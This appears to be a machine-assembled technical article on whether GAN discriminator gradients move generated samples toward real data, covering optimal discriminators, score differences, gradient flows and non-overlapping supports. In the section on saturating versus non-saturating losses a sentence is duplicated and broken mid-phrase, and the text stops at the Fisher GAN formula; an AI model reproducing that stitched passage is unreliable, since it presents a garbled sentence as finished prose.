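# Do Discriminator Gradients Move Generated Samples Toward the Data? Convergence and Failure in Generative Adversarial Networks

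## How does a discriminator's gradient move a generated sample?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other until one can produce new examples that resemble an existing collection, such as photographs of faces or handwritten digits. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the two networks to a team of counterfeiters and the police. A GAN makes each sample in a single pass through a network, whereas diffusion models, its main rivals in image generation, usually refine each sample over many passes. GANs also have a reputation for training badly, and much of the theory about them concerns why.

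The generator is the network that makes samples. Its input is a vector of random numbers $z$, the noise, which comes from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and its output is a sample $x = G(z)$. The generated distribution is the distribution of these outputs. The discriminator is the network that scores inputs. It takes an image (or whatever the data are), real or generated, and returns one number, the score $f(x)$. A higher score means "more like real data". The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability that the input is real:

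$$D(x) = \sigma(f(x)) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f(x)}}$$

Statisticians call $f$ the logit of $D$, since $f = \log\frac{D}{1-D}$.

The generator's loss contains no real data. Goodfellow (2017) pointed out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that the generator gets all its information about the training set through what the discriminator has learned, and suggested that the discriminator could equally be seen as a teacher. Whether a GAN learns the data therefore depends on whether the discriminator's signal leads the generator toward it.

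### The game and the training loop

Goodfellow and his co-authors set up a minimax game, in which one player raises a quantity that the other lowers:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability density of the real data, $q$ will denote the density of the generated distribution, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The first term is large when the discriminator gives real examples a high probability of being real, and the second is large when it gives generated samples a low probability of being real. The discriminator is trained as an ordinary two-class classifier with cross-entropy loss. The generator is trained toward the opposite goal and can affect only the second term.

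Training alternates between the networks. The algorithm of Goodfellow and colleagues draws a small batch of noise vectors and a batch of real examples, moves the discriminator's parameters a small step uphill on the objective, and repeats this $k$ times. Then it draws fresh noise and moves the generator's parameters one step downhill. They used $k=1$, which takes the least computation. They wrote that training the discriminator to its optimum before every generator step would take too much computation and would overfit on a finite dataset. Some practitioners update both networks at once, and in his tutorial Goodfellow preferred that version, with one step for each. Both versions are gradient descent-ascent, and neither solves the inner maximization in the formula.

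### From a score to a movement

Take one noise vector $z$ and the sample $x = G_\theta(z)$ that it produces, where $\theta$ stands for all the generator's parameters. The generator's loss on this sample is some function $\ell$ of the score, $\ell(f(x))$. The parameters affect the loss only by changing the sample, and the sample affects it only by changing the score, so the chain rule gives three factors:

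$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f(G_\theta(z))\big) = \ell'(f(x))\; J_\theta(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_x f(x)$$

The number $\ell'(f(x))$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the score. The vector $\nabla_x f(x)$ is the input gradient, the small change to the sample that raises its score fastest; for an image it is an image-sized array of brightness changes. The matrix $J_\theta(z)$, the generator's Jacobian, holds the rate at which each coordinate of the sample changes with each parameter. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, averaged over noise, is then

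$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\, w(x)\, J_\theta(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_x f(x) \Big], \qquad w(x) = -\ell'(f(x))$$

If a sample could move freely, without a generator network, the same loss would move it by a small multiple of $w(x)\,\nabla_x f(x)$. In a GAN, the transposed Jacobian converts that desired movement into a change in the generator's parameters. All samples share these parameters, so each sample's actual movement combines the input gradients at many samples and need not follow its own gradient. *Unifying GANs and Score-Based Diffusion as Generative Particle Models* (Franceschi, Gartrell and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact formula for this combination.

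The derivation also treats the discriminator as fixed. In practice, the discriminator depends on the generator because it was trained on the generator's earlier samples, but the update ignores this dependence. Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, argue that ignoring it changes which loss the generator effectively descends, and that most earlier analyses did not account for this.

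### Two generator losses, one direction

The minimax game gives the generator the loss $\ell = \log(1-D(x))$. Differentiating with respect to the score gives $\ell' = -D(x)$, so the weight on the input gradient is $w = D(x)$. This works poorly early in training, when generated samples look nothing like the data, because the discriminator gives them probabilities near zero and the weight is therefore near zero too. The loss has saturated, meaning it has gone flat.

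To remedy this, the 2014 paper has the generator minimize $-\log D(x)$ instead. The derivative is now $-(1-D(x))$, so the weight is $w = 1-D(x)$, which is close to one for those unconvincing samples. This non-saturating loss is the usual choice in practice. Goodfellow's tutorial gives a third loss, $-e^{f(x)}$, which is equivalent to maximum-likelihood training when the discriminator is optimal. Its weight is $e^{f(x)} = D(x)/(1-D(x))$. Leaving out constant factors, the weights compare as follows.

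| Generator loss | Weight on the input gradient | At $D=0.001$ | At $D=0.5$ | At $D=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating, $\log(1-D)$ | $D$ | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| Non-saturating, $-\log D$ | $1-D$ | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Maximum likelihood, $-e^{f}$ | $D/(1-D)$ | 0.001 | 1 | 999 |

All the weights are positive because each loss falls as the score rises. This makes $\ell'$ negative, so descending the loss always pushes the sample toward a higher score. In *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2019) split the gradient in the same way, into a scalar that sets the size of the push and a vector that sets its direction, and they observe that the non-saturating loss changes only the scalar. Changing the loss can therefore strengthen a push that is too weak, but it cannot correct the push's direction.

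The saturating and non-saturating losses push each sample in the same direction, but they aren't interchangeable, because the generator's update averages over samples and each loss weights them differently. The saturating loss gives the most weight to samples that the discriminator already rates as likely to be real.

the samples that already pass for real, and the non-saturating loss gives most weight to those that do not. With a different weighting the generator as a whole descends a different measure of mismatch between the two distributions, a point that *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) develops in detail.

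### Papers that use the opposite sign

Not everyone lets a high score mean "real". Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, write the objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\phi(\hat D(G(z)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\phi(-\hat D(x))\big], \qquad \phi(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$$

with the discriminator $\hat D$ again maximizing and the generator minimizing. Since $\phi$ increases, the discriminator does well here by giving generated samples high values and real ones low values. Putting $f = -\hat D$ turns the two terms into $\log(1-\sigma(f(G(z))))$ and $\log \sigma(f(x))$, which is the 2014 game again. The input gradient changes sign along with the score: a sample that moves against the gradient of $\hat D$ moves along the gradient of $f$. Penalties on the squared length of the gradient stay as they are. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues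 (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, follow the same convention as Mescheder and his co-authors, so their formulas need the same conversion.

The two papers led by Franceschi need more careful reading because their notation covers several losses. With the logistic loss of the original GAN, a high score means "real". With the linear loss of the Wasserstein GAN, a variant that compares average raw scores, their discriminator maximizes the average score over generated samples minus the average over real ones, so a high score means "generated".

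### The best possible discriminator

What the input gradient contains depends on what the discriminator has learned, and the cleanest case is a discriminator that has learned everything there is to learn about a fixed generator. At any point $x$ the objective contributes

$$p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))$$

If $D$ can take any value at any point, each point is a separate little maximization. Setting the derivative $p/D - q/(1-D)$ to zero gives the optimal discriminator of Goodfellow and colleagues, and from it the optimal score:

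$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}, \qquad f^*(x) = \log\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The optimal score is the logarithm of the ratio of the real density to the generated density. It is positive where real data are denser than generated samples, negative where they are sparser, and zero where the densities are equal. Where both densities are zero, the ratio is undefined and the objective does not constrain the discriminator.

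Taking the gradient splits the ratio into two parts:

$$\nabla_x f^*(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x) - \nabla_x \log q(x)$$

The first part points toward higher density of the real data, and the second points toward lower density of the generated samples. Diffusion model researchers call the gradient of a log density a "score", so they call this expression the score difference. This meaning of "score" is different from the discriminator's score. *The Score-Difference Flow for Implicit Generative Modeling* (2023) derives that the non-saturating loss pushes a sample in the direction of the score difference, scaled by the positive factor $1-D^*$. An appendix to *Few-Step Streaming Video Generation via Condition Shifting* (2026) gives both factors, $D^*$ for the saturating loss and $1-D^*$ for the non-saturating one.

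For example, suppose the generated distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and the real one is a Gaussian with mean 4, both with variance 1. The optimal score is $f^*(x) = 4x - 8$, so the input gradient is 4 everywhere and points right, toward the real data's mean for a typical generated sample. At $x=0$, the discriminator gives a probability of about 0.0003 that the sample is real, so the saturating loss pushes the sample with strength of about 0.001, while the non-saturating loss pushes it in the same direction with strength of about 4.

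### Three meanings of "toward the data"

In that example, the gradient is also 4 at a generated sample at $x=6$, and it pushes the sample to the right, away from the centre of the real data. Yet if every generated sample takes the same small step to the right, the generated distribution moves closer to the real one. Whether the gradient "points toward the data" therefore depends on whether the phrase refers to a single sample or to the whole distribution, and people who argue about GANs do not always use it in the same sense.

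Moving toward the data can mean that the gradient at a single generated sample points at some real sample. Zhou and colleagues look for this property.

Moving toward the data can also mean that a small step reduces some distance between the generated and real distributions. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that with the optimal discriminator, the objective equals $2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) - \log 4$, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions coincide. A generator step that lowers this objective, with the discriminator re-optimized afterwards, therefore reduces the divergence, regardless of how individual samples move.

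In the strictest sense, moving toward the data means that training settles at the point where $q = p$ and the discriminator returns one half everywhere. The 2014 paper also proves this, assuming that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that small updates act directly on the density $q$. Real training updates a network's parameters instead, and Goodfellow says in his tutorial that the proof, which depends on convexity, does not carry over. Steps toward the data do not guarantee that training settles, either. Mescheder and colleagues describe a GAN with one real point and one generated point, in which the discriminator pushes the generated point straight to the real one but is still pushing when it arrives, so the point overshoots.

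Three failures come up often in this literature. Vanishing gradients occur when the gradient that reaches the generator shrinks to almost zero, typically because the discriminator tells real from generated samples with near certainty. Non-convergence means the two networks keep circling or drift apart instead of settling at the solution. Mode collapse means the generator covers only some of the clusters, or modes, in the real data. For example, a GAN trained on handwritten digits might draw convincing ones and sevens but no other digits.

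## When real and generated data overlap, does the gradient point toward the data?

The most favourable conditions for a GAN are these: the real density $p$ and the generated density $q$ are smooth, both are positive over the same region, and the discriminator has reached its optimum. The input gradient is then the score difference

$$\nabla_x f^*(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x) - \nabla_x \log q(x)$$

Under these conditions the generated distribution always gets closer to the real one. Individual samples may still move away from the bulk of the data, and the improvement can be too slow to observe.

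### Attraction and repulsion

The first term pulls generated samples toward the real data, and the second pushes them away from each other. In *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching*, Xu, Nie and Vahdat (2025) use the same difference to train a one-step image generator to imitate a slower diffusion model. They explain the second term as a guard against mode collapse, because without it every sample would move toward a peak of the data density and stay there.

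Both terms are gradients of logarithms, so they measure relative change. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, doubling the real density throughout a neighbourhood leaves the attraction inside it unchanged. The gradient depends on the local shape of the two densities, not on the total probability in the neighbourhood. This causes the worst behaviour in the ideal case.

### A flow of particles

To find out what the field does to $q$ as a whole, set the generator network aside and treat each generated sample as a particle, a free point that moves with some velocity $v(x)$. Probability mass that leaves one place must arrive in another, which fixes how the density changes:

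$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot(q\,v)$$

A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log q(x) - \log p(x)]$, which is zero only when the distributions coincide. Differentiating it in time, substituting the equation above and integrating by parts gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\,v(x)\cdot\nabla f^*(x)\,\big]$$

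If every particle follows the input gradient, $v = \nabla f^*$, the right-hand side becomes $-\mathbb{E}_q\|\nabla f^*\|^2$, which is never positive. So the divergence falls as long as the gradient is nonzero at an appreciable share of the generated samples. The formula does not imply that any particle approaches a particular real example.

The input gradient is also the best direction in the sense that, among all velocity fields with the same mean squared speed, the one parallel to $\nabla f^*$ maximizes the average on the right. *The Score-Difference Flow for Implicit Generative Modeling* derives the same optimality result from the equations of probability flow.

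Mathematicians call the resulting path a Wasserstein gradient flow. Ordinary gradient descent moves a point in the direction that lowers a function most for a given step length. A Wasserstein gradient flow instead moves a whole distribution to lower a functional, a rule that assigns a number to each distribution, and the length of a step is the root-mean-square distance that the probability mass travels. Each particle's velocity is the negative gradient of the functional's first variation, which is the rate at which the functional changes as mass is added at $x$. For the KL divergence, the first variation is $\log q - \log p + 1$, and its negative gradient is $\nabla\log p - \nabla\log q$ again. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) traces the idea to a stepwise scheme by Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto, and notes that the equations for flow through a porous medium and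 for some models of crowds have the same structure.

Substituting the repulsion term $v = -\nabla \log q$ into the mass equation gives the heat equation, $\partial q/\partial t = \nabla\cdot\nabla q$. Repulsion therefore spreads the generated density exactly as random jitter would, although each particle moves deterministically.

### One family of losses

GAN losses multiply the input gradient by a positive weight $w(x)$, and the formula for the KL divergence takes this in its stride. With $v = w\,\nabla f^*$, the rate of change is $-\mathbb{E}_q[w\,\|\nabla f^*\|^2]$, still never positive. Yi, Zhu and Liu (2023), in *MonoFlow*, turned this observation into a general framework. Write $r = p/q$ for the density ratio and take any strictly increasing function $h$ of $\log r$. Particles that follow

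$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \nabla_x h(\log r(x)) = h'(\log r(x))\,\nabla_x \log r(x)$$

lower the KL divergence at every moment, because $h' > 0$.

They also connected these weights to the f-divergences, which measure mismatch as $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[g(r(x))]$ for a convex function $g$ with $g(1)=0$. The Wasserstein gradient flow of such a divergence has the weight $r^2 g''(r)$. Conversely, every smooth increasing $h$ gives the flow of some f-divergence. Xu and colleagues derived the same weight for diffusion distillation and tabulated its properties. Their entries correspond to the generator losses as follows, where "mode-seeking" means that the divergence tolerates a generator that omits part of the data.

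| Generator loss | Weight, as a function of $r$ | Divergence that the flow descends | Mode-seeking? | Variance of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, $-f$ | $1$ | $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ | Yes | – |
| Non-saturating | $1/(1+r)$ | Softened version of $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ | Yes | Low |
| Saturating | $r/(1+r)$ | Jensen–Shannon | Medium | Low |
| Maximum likelihood | $r$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ | No | High |

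Xu and colleagues call $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ the reverse KL divergence, but Franceschi and colleagues call it the forward one, so the formulas are less ambiguous than the names.

The discriminator's loss can also vary, as long as the discriminator's optimal output is a one-to-one function of $r$. For example, the least-squares GAN trains its discriminator by regression toward 1 on real data and 0 on generated data, so the optimal output is $r/(1+r)$, which increases with $r$. MonoFlow does not cover the Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator does not estimate a density ratio.

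Yi and colleagues tested the condition on $h$ with two-dimensional Gaussians. Their generator shifted and linearly transformed Gaussian noise, starting from mean $(1,1)$ with independent coordinates, and the target had mean $(0,0)$ with strongly correlated coordinates. They trained an ordinary discriminator and tried six generator losses. The two that increase with the log ratio worked, including $r^{1.5}$, which does not correspond to a valid divergence if the generator is taken to minimize it directly. The other four used the formula of a valid divergence, such as the chi-square $\mathbb{E}_q[(r-1)^2]$, directly as the generator's loss, and all failed. The chi-square loss, for example, failed because its effective weight, $2r(1-r)$, is negative where $r>1$, so it pushes samples away from regions where the generator has too few.

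Among losses that satisfy the condition, the choice made little difference as long as the weights were not tiny. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the non-saturating, raw-score and arcsinh losses reached Fréchet Inception Distances (FID) of 21.3, 20.8 and 21.3. FID measures how close generated images are to real ones, and lower is better. The saturating loss produces tiny weights when $r$ is small, and Yi and colleagues fixed this on handwritten digits by adding a constant of 3 or 5 to the score inside the sigmoid. At a score of $-5$, adding 5 raises the weight from 0.007 to 0.5 without changing the gradient's direction.

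### Three examples in one dimension

In a favorable case, the real data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the generated samples follow a Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 1. The log ratio of the real density to the generated density is $-3x + 4.5$, so its gradient is $-3$ everywhere, and almost every generated sample moves toward the bulk of the data. About one sample in 740 already lies to the left of 0, and it too must move left for the generated distribution to match the data. Particles that follow the unweighted field all shift together, and the generated mean at time $t$ is $3e^{-t}$. A particle that starts at 4 ends at 1, staying one unit above the generated mean. The KL divergence starts at 4.5 and shrinks as $e^{-2t}$.

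In the next example, both distributions have mean 0, but the generated one has standard deviation 0.5 instead of 1. The attraction is $-x$, the repulsion is $+4x$, and the gradient is $3x$. Every generated sample moves away from the data's peak, which is the right direction because about 68% of generated samples lie within half a unit of 0, compared with only 38% of real ones. This widens the generated distribution, whose variance follows $1 - 0.75e^{-2t}$ and approaches the correct value of 1. A test of whether each sample moves toward the most typical real data would fail this gradient at every point. The same test would pass the attraction alone, even though that would shrink the generated distribution to a single point.

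The trouble comes in the third example. Half the real data follow a Gaussian with mean $-4$ and half a Gaussian with mean 4, both with variance 1, and the generator produces only the right-hand cluster, perfectly. The ratio is $r(x) = \tfrac12(1+e^{-8x})$, and its logarithm has the gradient

$$\nabla_x f^*(x) = -\frac{8}{1+e^{8x}}$$

At $x = 4$, the middle of the generated cluster, the gradient is about $-10^{-13}$. The sign is correct, since half the samples ought to move left, but the size is negligible. At $x=1$ the gradient is only $-0.003$. It reaches $-4$ at $x=0$, but only about one generated sample in 32,000 falls to the left of that point.

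At $x=4$, the optimal discriminator gives a probability of one third that a sample is real, because generated samples are twice as dense there as real ones. But it gives almost the same probability across the whole cluster, so its gradient there is close to zero. A generator trained on this gradient gets almost no push toward the missing mode.

Switching to another loss in the table barely helps in practice. At $x=4$ the weights range from one third to 1, so a gradient of $10^{-13}$ stays negligible. The maximum-likelihood loss helps only in theory. Its weight $r$ grows enormous on the left, and the KL divergence would initially fall at a rate of about 32 per unit of time. But roughly 98% of that rate comes from samples to the left of $-2$, which the generator draws about once in a billion tries. This is an extreme case of the high variance listed in the table. In their image experiments,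 Xu and colleagues found that no divergence was best on every task. Divergences with better mode coverage generally did better on CIFAR-10, and those with lower variance did better on the larger and more varied ImageNet-64 and text-to-image tasks.

With infinitely many particles and unlimited time, the flow would still correct the third example. The few particles in the left tail leave first, the generated density behind them thins, and the repulsion term then drives others into the gap. Particles cannot overtake one another in one dimension, so the left half of the generated cluster must eventually follow. The density evolves exactly as it would under random jitter, so the usual calculation for randomly moving particles crossing a sparsely populated gap can estimate how long this takes. It gives a time constant of roughly 1,600 units, compared with one unit for the shifting mean in the first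 example.

### What has been proved about convergence

Theorem 3.1 of *MonoFlow* states that the particles' distribution reaches $p$ as time goes to infinity. The proof shows that the KL divergence keeps falling, but it does not adequately justify the conclusion that the divergence falls to zero, because a quantity that keeps falling and cannot go below zero may settle at a positive value.

Huang and Zhang (2022), in *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge*, supply a fuller argument for the flow of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the one that corresponds to the original minimax game. In the notation used here, their particles follow

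$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \tfrac12\, D^*(x)\,\big(\nabla\log p(x) - \nabla\log q(x)\big)$$

This is half the push from the saturating loss. The analysis assumes that the real density is positive everywhere, that its logarithm is bounded on every bounded region, and that the logarithm and its gradient have finite mean squares under the real data. It also assumes that the starting density is everywhere at most a constant $\beta$ times the real density.

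The proof first shows that the Jensen–Shannon divergence never increases along the flow. It then shows that the squared gradient of the ratio $q/p$, averaged over the real data and integrated over all time, is at most $(1+\beta)\beta^2$. Because this integral is finite, the averaged squared gradient must come arbitrarily close to zero at arbitrarily late times. At those times the ratio is nearly constant, and the constant must be close to 1 because both densities integrate to one. The divergence therefore approaches zero along those times, and because it never increases, it converges to zero along the whole flow.

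The density converges in the sense that the integral of $|q - p|$ over all space and the Jensen–Shannon divergence both tend to zero. The theorem guarantees nothing about individual samples. The velocity field may be too rough to determine a unique path from each starting point, and Huang and Zhang prove only that the density at each time is unique. They also give no rate of convergence.

The theorem gives no convergence rate, and the three examples show how much that matters. The first fails the theorem's conditions, because with the generated mean at 3 the ratio $q/p = e^{3x-4.5}$ grows without limit, yet the KL flow converges exponentially fast. The third satisfies them with $\beta = 2$, so the theorem guarantees that the generator's particles will reach the missing mode. The weight in Huang and Zhang's flow never exceeds one half, and there is no reason to expect it to reach the mode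 faster than the KL flow did. The guarantee can therefore hold even if a training run looks like permanent mode collapse from start to finish.

### Where the assumptions give way

The flow can stop before the generated distribution matches the real one if the real density is not positive everywhere. Suppose that the real data form two smooth bumps with a stretch of zero density between them, each bump holding half the probability, and that the generator reproduces both shapes perfectly but puts 90% of its samples in one. The ratio of real to generated density is then constant on each bump, at $5/9$ on one and 5 on the other. The gradient is therefore zero at every generated sample, so the flow stops and the KL divergence stays at about 0.37. *MonoFlow* requires only that $p$ be a proper probability distribution, a condition this example meets. Image data cannot meet Huang and Zhang's stricter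 requirement of a positive density everywhere, if only because pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum.

Reading a density ratio off a trained classifier is routine, and *One-step Diffusion Models with Bregman Density Ratio Matching* (2025) does so with the logit of its classifier. But the ratio can be inaccurate, because the classifier sees finite batches and takes only a few steps between generator updates. Yi and colleagues justify the few steps by arguing that the samples move so little each time that the old discriminator remains nearly right. That may be so where samples are plentiful. In the third example, most batches contain nothing between the clusters, so the score there depends on how the network interpolates, and an error of one part in a million in the slope at $x=4$ would be ten million times larger than the true signal. Such errors could push samples toward the missing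 mode or away from it. Xu and colleagues likewise observed, in a two-dimensional test, that the two estimated score terms often disagreed most where the data were sparse, and they consider it an advantage that some weights shrink the push there. Methods that estimate a velocity directly from batches of samples, such as *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026), do not need the classifier but still depend on what the batches contain.

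The theory also assumes that samples move continuously, but training moves them in discrete steps. In the first example, if the discriminator is re-optimized before each step, a step of size $\alpha$ along the unweighted field multiplies the generated mean by $1-\alpha$. A step size of 0.5 halves the error. A step size of 2 makes the mean alternate between 3 and $-3$ indefinitely, and a larger one makes the error grow, even though the gradient points toward the data at every step.

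Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto's scheme avoids this overshoot by choosing the next distribution to minimize the divergence plus a penalty, the squared distance travelled divided by $2\tau$. In the same example it moves the mean from 3 to $3/(1+\tau)$, which is on the correct side for every $\tau$. In *A Unifying View of Variational Generative Wasserstein Flows*, Caucheteux, Bonet and Korba (2026) show that ordinary GAN training corresponds to removing the penalty, and they test the penalty on CIFAR-10 with $\tau$ set to 0.01, 1 and 100. For f-divergences, a well-chosen penalty gave moderate but consistent improvements in FID. The smallest $\tau$ often made training slow or unstable, and the largest tended to give worse results, closer to those of training with no penalty. They had to tune $\tau$ for each divergence and network, so the small-step theory gives a reason to limit movement but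 doesn't determine by how much.

Real GANs also do not move samples independently, because one generator produces them all. Huang and Zhang prove that the original GAN update is equivalent to moving each sample along their flow, then taking one gradient step to fit the generator to the moved samples. They warn that the fitting step alone can take the generator off the flow.

Finally, a generator may not have the density that the theory requires. If it maps a short noise vector to an image with many more pixels, its outputs lie on a low-dimensional surface in the space of images. *DiffRatio* (2025) points out that the density of a one-step generator may then be undefined, and so may the KL divergence. Caucheteux and colleagues add that f-divergences suit only distributions with the same support, the set of points where a distribution places its probability. *DiffRatio* borrows a remedy from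 diffusion models and adds Gaussian noise to both real and generated samples. The noisy distributions have smooth densities that overlap everywhere, so the score difference is defined again, but it now compares noisy data with noisy samples.

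## What does the gradient say when real and generated data do not overlap?

A density ratio is useful only where both densities are positive, which is probably never the case for images. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like static. Researchers therefore usually assume that real photographs lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a sheet of paper in a room. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked out how this affects the discriminator's gradient, and later papers usually start from their argument.

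### Two thin sets that barely meet

Generated samples also lie on a thin set, because the noise vector has far fewer dimensions than the image. This needs a proof, since a continuous curve can fill a whole square. Sinn and Rawat (2017), in *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training*, use such curves to show that a continuous function of a single random number can reproduce data that fill a space of many dimensions. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that ordinary networks cannot do this when the noise has fewer dimensions than the image. If a network alternates linear layers with standard activation functions, its outputs lie in a countable collection of manifolds, none of higher dimension than the noise, so the collection has zero volume in the space of images.

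Two thin sets rarely coincide. Two curves on a page may cross at a few points, but they would overlap along a stretch only by coincidence, and a tiny random shift would end the overlap. Arjovsky and Bottou prove the same for manifolds. After an arbitrarily small random shift, two manifolds either don't meet or cross without being tangent. The crossing has a lower dimension than either manifold, so if each distribution spreads smoothly over its own manifold, the crossing has probability zero under both. A generator's position is not random, since training pushes it toward the data, but an exact match would require exact parameters, and a slight error in them is enough to spoil it.

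When real and generated data do not overlap, a perfect discriminator exists. If the two sets are a distance $\delta$ apart, the discriminator $D$ can equal 1 within $\delta/3$ of the real set and 0 within $\delta/3$ of the generated set, with a smooth transition between. This discriminator classifies every sample correctly and is constant around each one, so its gradient there is zero. A similar construction works for sets that cross, if the points where they cross are excluded.

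When the real and generated data do not overlap, the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals its maximum, $\log 2$, and the KL divergence is infinite in both directions, however close the two sets are. Both divergences are the same for parallel lines a millimetre apart as for parallel lines a kilometre apart. Moving the generator slightly therefore does not change the divergence it is supposed to reduce.

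### What each generator loss does with a perfect discriminator

Since $D = \sigma(f)$, the gradient of the probability is $\nabla D = D(1-D)\nabla f$. The pushes that the two standard losses give a sample can then be written as

$$\text{saturating: } D\,\nabla f = \frac{\nabla D}{1-D}, \qquad \text{non-saturating: } (1-D)\,\nabla f = \frac{\nabla D}{D}$$

At a generated sample, the perfect discriminator has $D=0$ and $\nabla D=0$. The gradient of the saturating loss is therefore zero, and that of the non-saturating loss is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

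Real discriminators are only nearly perfect, so Arjovsky and Bottou ask what happens as they improve. Let $\epsilon$ bound the discriminator's error, counting errors in both its value and its slope, and let $M^2$ bound the average squared size of the generator's Jacobian. For the saturating loss they prove

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G_\theta(z)))]\big\| < M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

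The bound holds because, at a generated sample, the slope of $D$ is at most $\epsilon$ and $1-D$ is at least $1-\epsilon$, so their ratio is at most $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ the gradient is smaller than about $0.0101M$, and with $\epsilon = 0.001$ the limit is about ten times lower. A user of this loss has to choose between a poor discriminator, whose gradient does not follow the divergence, and a good one, whose gradient is close to zero.

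With the non-saturating loss, the numerator and denominator of the generator's gradient both consist of the discriminator's errors. Arjovsky and Bottou model these errors as independent Gaussian noise centred on zero. Their ratio then follows a Cauchy distribution, which has such heavy tails that its variance is not finite and its mean is undefined. The average of independent Cauchy variables is also a Cauchy variable, so a larger batch does not make the updates less erratic. Because the distribution is symmetric around zero, updates clipped to keep them finite average to zero and give the generator no guidance.

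The noise model is crude. Arjovsky and Bottou concede that its assumption of independent errors in value and slope is too strong. The model also makes $D$ negative half the time, which is impossible for a sigmoid output. When a sigmoid discriminator gives a generated sample a probability near zero of being real, the non-saturating push is approximately the slope of the score, $\nabla f$, which is finite. The theorem is better evidence that the updates can be large and erratic than that they follow a Cauchy distribution.

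When real and generated data do not overlap, further discriminator training can shrink the gradient from the saturating loss while increasing the gradient from the non-saturating loss. Suppose a generated sample is 0.1 away from a real one, and the discriminator's score rises linearly from $-s$ at the generated sample to $+s$ at the real one. At $s=5$, the slope is 100, and the gradient at the generated sample has size 0.67 under the saturating loss and 99 under the non-saturating loss. After more training, at $s=10$, the slope is 200, and the gradients are 0.009 and 200.

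### Freezing the generator

Arjovsky and Bottou tested this on a DCGAN, a widely copied convolutional GAN for images. They trained it for 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the training data), froze the generator at each stage, and trained a discriminator from scratch against it. The discriminator's error fell rapidly toward zero at every stage, even after 25 epochs, when the samples looked very good. Its accuracy sometimes reached 1 in fewer than 50 iterations.

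They also measured the gradient the generator would receive from the new discriminator. With the saturating loss, its norm shrank by up to five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator iterations. With the non-saturating loss, the norm grew quickly and became noisier, except where the DCGAN had already converged. Updates made with these large gradients visibly damaged the samples.

The experiment confirms the theory about the gradient's size but did not measure its direction. Updates can damage samples because they point the wrong way or because they are too large, and the gradient norm cannot show which is the cause.

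Sinn and Rawat think that a perfect discriminator does not require thin manifolds. Training uses only a finite sample of the real distribution. Two finite samples drawn from continuous distributions almost surely have no point in common, even if the distributions are identical. The optimal discriminator therefore returns 1 on the sampled real points and 0 on the sampled generated ones, and its value anywhere else is arbitrary. Sinn and Rawat consider this the primary reason for vanishing gradients, and a simpler one than thin manifolds. It describes well what a discriminator could do by memorizing, but it explains the DCGAN result less well, because 50 iterations are hardly enough to memorize a large image collection. The discriminator more likely found a general difference between real and generated images.

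### A gradient with nothing to tell

Zhou and colleagues argue that a gradient can fail in its direction as well as its size. They call a gradient uninformative when its direction carries no information about where the real data are, and they distinguish this from vanishing, where the gradient is too small. A gradient can have either defect without the other, so making an uninformative gradient larger would not fix it.

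An unrestricted discriminator's optimal score at $x$ depends only on the real density $p(x)$ and the generated density $q(x)$. If there are no real data in a small region around a generated sample, $p$ is zero throughout that region. The optimal score and its gradient at the sample are therefore the same whether the real data lie to the left, to the right or a thousand units away.

Changing the loss does not remove this limitation, because it comes from the unrestricted function class. The least-squares GAN was designed to avoid vanishing gradients. On non-overlapping data, its optimal score is 0 at every generated sample and 1 at every real one, and the generator's loss still has a nonzero slope with respect to the score. But nothing determines how the score changes as a generated sample moves.

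Some GANs restrict the discriminator and keep the defect. The Fisher GAN limits the average squared score under a reference distribution $\mu$ that covers both the real and generated data. Its optimal score is

$$f^*(x) = \frac{1}{F}\,\frac{p(x)-q(x)}{\mu(x)}$$

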